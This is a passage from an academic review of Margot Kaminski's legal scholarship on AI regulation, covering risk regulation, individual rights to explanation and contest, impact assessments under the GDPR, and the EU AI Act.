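Green had different doubts, and proposed relying on institutional oversight of government algorithms instead of on individual overseers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds a technical reason for caution. It classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds limits on what any of them can achieve, and warns against scapegoating people who had no control over the failure. The paper mostly supports Crootof and her co-authors, but it makes them seem a little too confident that regulators can get it right.

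### "Regulating the Risks of AI"

*Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski's other 2022 paper, examines what lawmakers commit themselves to when they describe the harms of AI as risks. She wrote it alone, and the *Boston University Law Review* published it in 2023.

She illustrates the choice with a fatal crash that can be told as the story of a careless driver and one victim. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car alerted its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators found that Vasquez had been streaming a video, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

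When the story is told in terms of risk, it is mostly about Uber. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and kept the shifts long, although people are known to stop paying attention to machines that usually work. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking, which in Volvo's tests would have avoided the crash seventeen times out of twenty. Kaminski thinks this version is in many ways more accurate. But people take risks to gain some benefit, so a regulator who tries to reduce the risk of such deaths has tacitly accepted that the cars will be on the road and that some people will die.

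#### What a focus on risk leaves out

Kaminski most fears losing the option of not using a system at all. She borrows legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" to describe the habit of trying to fix a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. One of her examples is a program that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Because the program estimated need from past spending, and hospitals had spent less on equally sick Black patients, it cut the number of Black patients it identified by more than half. The researchers who found this wanted to improve the measure rather than end the program.

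They were arguably right, because a better measure would get extra care to more of the people who need it. Her example of NarxCare, software that rates patients' risk of abusing opioids, is more troubling. Critics say the people it flags for visiting many doctors are often cancer patients seeing several specialists. Kaminski writes that few people seriously propose scrapping such monitoring, even though it might not work. Doctors are the humans in the loop and formally make the final decision, but most states require them to consult the databases or risk losing their licences, so they have a strong reason to refuse to prescribe opioids.

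Risk regulation also works best on things people can measure. A regulator can set a limit for a chemical, but no one knows what threshold to set for an injury to dignity. The draft AI Act would nonetheless have required testing against predefined metrics and thresholds in a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Someone still has to decide what counts as fair, and if engineers or a private standards body do so, people can mistake a political choice for a technical one.

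Finally, this kind of regulation usually provides no compensation to victims, and without lawsuits, regulators have no court decisions to show them over time where their rules fall short. Kaminski compared five legal regimes, from the EU's data protection law to a bill in Washington State, and found that they relied heavily on companies to assess themselves. None set up a true licensing system, and they made little use of required kill switches or emergency protocols.

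#### Four models

Kaminski distinguishes at least four kinds of risk regulation. The most quantitative kind, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s, weighs measured harms against benefits. A second kind serves democratic oversight. American environmental law, for instance, requires a published study of a project's effects before work starts, so that the public can debate them. A third kind comes from the Hampton Report, a 2005 British government review, and directs inspectors to the riskiest firms and activities. The draft AI Act derives from this approach. The fourth is enterprise risk management, in which a company continually looks for dangers in its own operations, perhaps with government guidance.

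The distinction matters because people use "impact assessment" to mean different things. A campaigner may expect a public document that she can criticise. A company may expect an internal exercise, and say that its staff will be less frank about problems if outsiders can read the results. Both may support a bill that requires impact assessments and discover only later that they wanted different laws. Kaminski is sceptical that companies will reduce risks for the public without outside scrutiny. She also admits that public review has drawbacks, because nobody can run a public consultation every time a program changes.

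#### From the draft to the published version

In an abstract of *Regulating the Risks of AI* dated 19 August 2022, shortly before the conference, Kaminski (2022) promised to close with suggestions, including conditional licensing, liability and design mandates. In the published abstract, she omits that promise and writes more about the faults of risk regulation. The article still discusses conditional licensing and liability but ends with only a short paragraph on alternatives, so she seems to have moved towards diagnosing problems. She thanks participants at We Robot and at a Colorado workshop for commenting on drafts or suggesting reading, but does not say who prompted what.

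Kaminski is blunter in the shorter Lawfare version, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*. She tells regulators to move beyond their narrow focus on impact assessments, or at least add to it, and says they will have to do better than "light-touch risk regulation".

#### How well the argument holds up

Matthew Scherer and others had already argued that ordinary lawsuits handle AI harms poorly, because it is hard to show who caused a harm or could have foreseen it, and experts are expensive. Kaminski grants that these arguments are often convincing and that American tort law, which compensates people for injuries, will not reach many AI harms. This somewhat weakens her complaint about missing liability. A job applicant who cannot tell why a program rejected her gains little from a right to sue. The individual right to contest a decision, which Kaminski also favours, looks more useful, since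 the applicant could have her case reviewed without first proving who was at fault.

Her evidence that lawmakers had converged on risk regulation was also weaker than it looks. Of the five regimes she compared, only the EU's data protection law was binding at the time. The others were two American bills, the draft AI Act, and voluntary guidance. The EU's adoption of the AI Act in 2024 strengthened her claim, at least for Europe. But the final Act lets people complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, so her criticism that it gave individuals no rights applies only to the draft.

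## Co-authors, students and the literature on AI accountability

Most of Kaminski's joint work on AI develops an argument she first made alone. In *Binary Governance* (2019), she argued that people need both individual rights and oversight of whole systems to hold automated decisions to account. She dated her draft 12 March 2019, seven weeks before the Boulder conference on explainable AI, so she already had the idea when she organised the discussion.

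### Why two kinds of accountability

Kaminski thinks automated decisions are hard to govern largely because people disagree about why anyone should govern them. Suppose a bank uses software to refuse loans. The most common worry, which she called "instrumental" in her 2019 interview, is that the software may be wrong or biased. System-wide tools, such as technical requirements before the bank starts using the software and audits afterwards, suit this worry well. An auditor can compare thousands of refusals, which an applicant can't do because she sees only her own.

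Other critics object on grounds of dignity, even when the software makes no mistakes. Some, mostly in Europe, think that letting a machine decide about a person treats her as an object. Others object that the software judges an applicant by how similar people have behaved rather than as an individual. A version more familiar to Americans concerns autonomy. If companies use secret profiles to choose which offers people see, they narrow people's choices without their knowledge and can manipulate them. Kaminski's example is Cambridge Analytica, which targeted American voters before the 2016 election.

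The remaining worry, which she calls justificatory, is whether the whole way of deciding is legitimate. That depends partly on the reasons behind a decision and on whether anyone can consider facts the program leaves out. A police officer can see why it matters that a speeding driver is on the way to hospital, but a machine may not take that into account.

No single method deals with all of this, so Kaminski combines individual due process rights with what she calls collaborative governance, in which regulators develop rules and practices with the companies they regulate. The companies know their own software, but they may steer the rules in their favour. Kaminski argues that the arrangement will fail unless it is also accountable to the public and to the people the software affects.

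Her main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which has both halves but mostly excludes outsiders from the second. She thinks an impact assessment should be a conversation between the company, the regulator and third parties such as the people affected. Under the GDPR, companies largely use these assessments internally or, at most, show them to regulators.

This gives individual rights a second use. One applicant's explanation reveals little about the bank's software, but a campaign group or newspaper that collects hundreds of explanations might be able to show how the software treats applicants as a whole. Kaminski admits that this would be slow and expensive and take a lot of coordination. If it worked, though, individual rights would be useful even to someone who cares only about error and bias.

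Kaminski built partly on other scholars' work. In 2018 she recommended an article by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the remedy people were looking for, and Kaminski valued their guide to how EU law might regulate algorithms beyond individual due process.

#### The objection to individual rights

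Ari Waldman, a law professor then at Northeastern University, argued in *Privacy's Rights Trap* that individual rights make privacy look like each person's responsibility when it should be a core duty of companies. He also thought rights crowd out structural reform. Solove takes a milder view in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*. He considers rights an important part of privacy law but thinks people often expect far more of them than they can deliver.

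Kaminski responded to this kind of criticism in a 2022 essay, *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*. She called much of it valid and agreed that rights are not enough by themselves, but still considered them necessary. She argued that they express the ideas of dignity and autonomy behind privacy law worldwide, and that they may help American privacy laws survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. She also repeated that rights are part of how a system of governance works.

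The point about dignity is her best answer, because even the best audit doesn't give a refused applicant a reason or a hearing. The point about governance is weaker. If the trouble with the GDPR is that outsiders cannot see impact assessments, a legislature could make companies publish them, and campaigners would no longer need to gather the information through individual requests. The GDPR also counts against Waldman's claim about crowding out, since it both gives people rights and puts extensive duties on companies.

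### Explanations from impact assessments

Gianclaudio Malgieri, a doctoral researcher in Brussels when he spoke at the May 2019 conference, helped Kaminski connect the two halves of her scheme. The GDPR requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before some risky uses of personal data. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2019), Kaminski and Malgieri called on organisations to use this process to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their systems.

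The bank, for instance, would have to find out and record what data its software uses, how it scores people and which groups it may treat unfairly. It could then use this assessment to describe the system to the public, explain its effects on a particular group and tell one applicant why it refused her. Without the assessment, the bank might have nothing useful to tell her.

Kaminski and Malgieri wrote that the GDPR's individual tools aim at "legibility", meaning that a person who uses her rights should be able to understand the system. Malgieri brought this idea from his 2017 work with Giovanni Comandé, in which they argued that the GDPR gives people a right to legible automated decisions.

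The proposal adds little work because it builds on what the law already requires, but like any impact assessment, it depends on the bank being honest about its own software.

### A right to contest decisions

Explaining an AI decision to someone does not change it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that people should also be able to challenge such decisions through a procedure modelled on due process. American proposals at the time concentrated on impact assessments and audits, and Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right.

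The GDPR gave people a right to contest some automated decisions, but regulators had offered no meaningful guidance on what this involved. A court hearing for every refused loan or deleted post would be far too slow and expensive. Kaminski and Urban therefore studied procedures that private companies already run on a large scale and derived four basic models for an appeal.

Two of their American examples show how much the design matters. Under copyright law, a platform can avoid liability by promptly removing a video when someone complains, so it has little reason to side with the person who posted it. Under credit card billing law, the card company must investigate a disputed charge and cannot collect the money in the meantime. An appeal against a loan refusal could resemble either one, and the applicant would have a much better chance if the law gave the bank firm duties and deadlines.

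Kaminski and Urban also saw that the person who hears the appeal may trust the machine too much, a problem Kaminski later examined in "Humans in the Loop". The right is of little use without notice and an explanation.

It also depends on people using it. Someone who has just lost her benefits may have neither the time nor the confidence to appeal, and those who do appeal may not be the people the system treats worst. Kaminski's next paper with Malgieri partly addresses this.

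### Rights for groups

Kaminski and Malgieri presented a draft of *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* at the 2023 privacy scholars' workshop in Boulder and published the article in 2025. They start from the fact that AI and surveillance often harm whole communities. When a federal appeals court considered Baltimore's aerial surveillance, for example, it looked at what the flights did to the city's majority Black neighbourhoods as well as to individuals.

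Lawmakers have begun to give such groups a say. The GDPR provides for consulting affected people during impact assessments, and Colorado's facial recognition law required a task force, on which Kaminski sat, to include their representatives. California's draft rules of November 2024 encouraged companies to involve outsiders in their risk assessments, but the wording was only that an assessment "may involve" them.

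Kaminski and Malgieri have a good explanation for this vagueness. Community activists want affected people to have real power over a system, including the power to reject it. Companies and regulators who think in terms of risk management want to consult people so that the system runs with fewer problems. Both groups can support a law on "stakeholder participation", but the resulting law tends to be soft and seldom lets anyone reject a system.

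The authors recommend firmer duties, along with money and expertise for participating groups. They also want consultation on individual systems to be more closely linked to decisions about general policy. Their most ambitious proposal is a group right to contest AI. For example, a tenants' organisation could challenge the results of a screening program that landlords were already using, and a successful challenge would have to affect the program's design or even whether landlords could keep using it.

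This would fill the gap Kaminski found in the GDPR in 2019, and it answers part of Waldman's objection, because an organisation can carry burdens that one person cannot. But it raises the problem of who may speak for a group whose members disagree. Part of the article defines who should participate, though the authors say they cannot solve every problem of democratic participation. In a shorter essay of her own, *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski wrote that none of the laws she examined adequately works out how to give affected people the information and expertise they need.

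### European law for American lawyers

Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown wrote two articles with Kaminski. "An American's Guide to the GDPR" (2021) introduced American lawyers to European data protection. In "Constructing AI Speech" (2024), they examined how the law "constructs" a technology. Their approach asks what kind of object the law treats the technology as, what values come with that choice, and which institutions oversee the technology.

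Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the same method to the EU's new law in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025). They argue that the Act largely treats a high-risk AI system as a product, like a machine or a toy, when it could have treated the system as a bureaucratic process. Product safety law accepts some level of harm and relies on recalls when things go wrong, whereas the question under human rights law is usually whether someone has violated a right, however small the measurable damage.

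The choice also affects who checks the systems. Outside assessors check systems that raise safety concerns, while companies mostly self-certify systems that affect fundamental rights. Finland planned to make its transport and communications agency the main contact point for the Act, and Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Such agencies may be very good at finding faulty equipment but have little experience with discrimination.

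Kaminski and Selbst call the EU AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its fines are heavy but much of its substance is soft. The Act requires, for instance, that training data be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and leaves two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what companies must do. A company that follows the standards is presumed to obey the law, so the standards could become the real rules even though no legislature voted on them.

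In Kaminski's terms, the AI Act provides system-wide accountability but very little individual accountability. The authors find this "bizarre" in a law meant partly to protect fundamental rights. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to a data protection authority and sue if dissatisfied with the answer, and the national court can then refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act gives people no comparable right to sue, so fewer cases about rights may reach the Court of Justice.

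In a dispute over automated mobile phone bills, a Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice whether the AI Act's right to an explanation lets a customer find out how the company calculated the charges, and whether a judge must be able to review such automated decisions. The authors acknowledge that people keep their rights under other European laws, and that this partly justifies the Act's product safety approach. But they warn other countries against copying the Act, because it makes little sense without those laws.

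Selbst is also writing a casebook, *Artificial Intelligence Law*, with Kaminski and Paul Ohm (Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst 2026), based on a course that Ohm first taught at Georgetown in 2023. They think there is now enough AI law for an ordinary lecture course with a final exam, and they are putting cases, statutes and rules ahead of theory. The book was still forthcoming in May 2026, but they had posted a draft table of contents and announced that Foundation Press would publish the first edition in time for professors to adopt it that autumn. If many professors adopt it, the book will probably shape how students see the field, although its focus on primary law leaves less room for Kaminski's own proposals.

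### Conference speakers who became co-authors

Five people on the programmes of the 2019 Boulder conferences later published with Kaminski or are writing the casebook with her.

| Person | Part in the 2019 conferences | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Gianclaudio Malgieri | Panellist, 3 May | Impact assessments (draft 2019); stakeholder participation (2025) |
| Meg Leta Jones | Panellist, 3 May and 6 September | GDPR guide (2021); "Constructing AI Speech" (2024) |
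| Andrew Selbst | Panellist, 3 May | AI Act guide (2025); casebook (forthcoming in May 2026) |
| Nicholson Price | Moderator, 3 May | "Humans in the Loop" (2023) |
| Rebecca Crootof | Panellist, 6 September | "Humans in the Loop" (2023) |

Not all of these partnerships began at the conferences. Jones had thanked Kaminski for comments on an article in 2015, and Crootof and Kaminski were both discussants at We Robot in 2016. Kaminski drafted "Binary Governance" before the first conference and thanked Malgieri, Price and Selbst for detailed comments on it, though some of those comments may have come after it. She had also done part of her research at the Scuola Sant'Anna in Pisa, where Malgieri's earlier co-author Comandé teaches.

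The timing most strongly suggests a link between the conference and a later collaboration in Malgieri's case. His first paper with Kaminski is dated 18 September 2019, less than five months after he spoke in Boulder. The conference may have helped them plan it, but they already shared a subject and an academic circle. Kaminski seems to have invited several people whose work she knew and then kept working with them.

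### Who has used the work

In March 2026 the University of Colorado's research database counted 96 citations of Kaminski's "Binary Governance". That is weak evidence of influence because scholars often cite an article in passing or only to show that a debate exists.

Researchers who study how to design appeals against AI decisions have drawn on the four models in Kaminski and Urban's article on the right to contest. Waldman's essay rejects at least the hope that more individual rights will fix privacy law. He thanked Kaminski in it, so the disagreement is between scholars who know each other's work. Kaminski has in turn drawn on Claire Boine and David Rolnick's paper on general-purpose AI, which she discussed at We Robot in 2023. Her guide with Selbst cites the published version to support the point that such systems fit the product model badly.

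Effects on legislation are harder to establish. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, let people appeal some harmful AI decisions and have a human review them where technically feasible. Kaminski and Urban had proposed something similar, and Kaminski had lectured on the idea in Boulder about eighteen months before the act passed. But legislators could just as easily have taken it from European law, which had included a right to contest since 2018.

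According to her Harvard profile, Kaminski also won the Future of Privacy Forum's 2020 Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award. Privacy specialists apparently thought policymakers should read her work, though the award isn't evidence that any policymaker acted on it.

There is little evidence on students. The privacy lawyer Andrea Maciejewski, who spoke at the 2022 conference, is a former student of Kaminski's, but none of these articles has a Colorado student as co-author. The centre's student placement figures cover all its initiatives.
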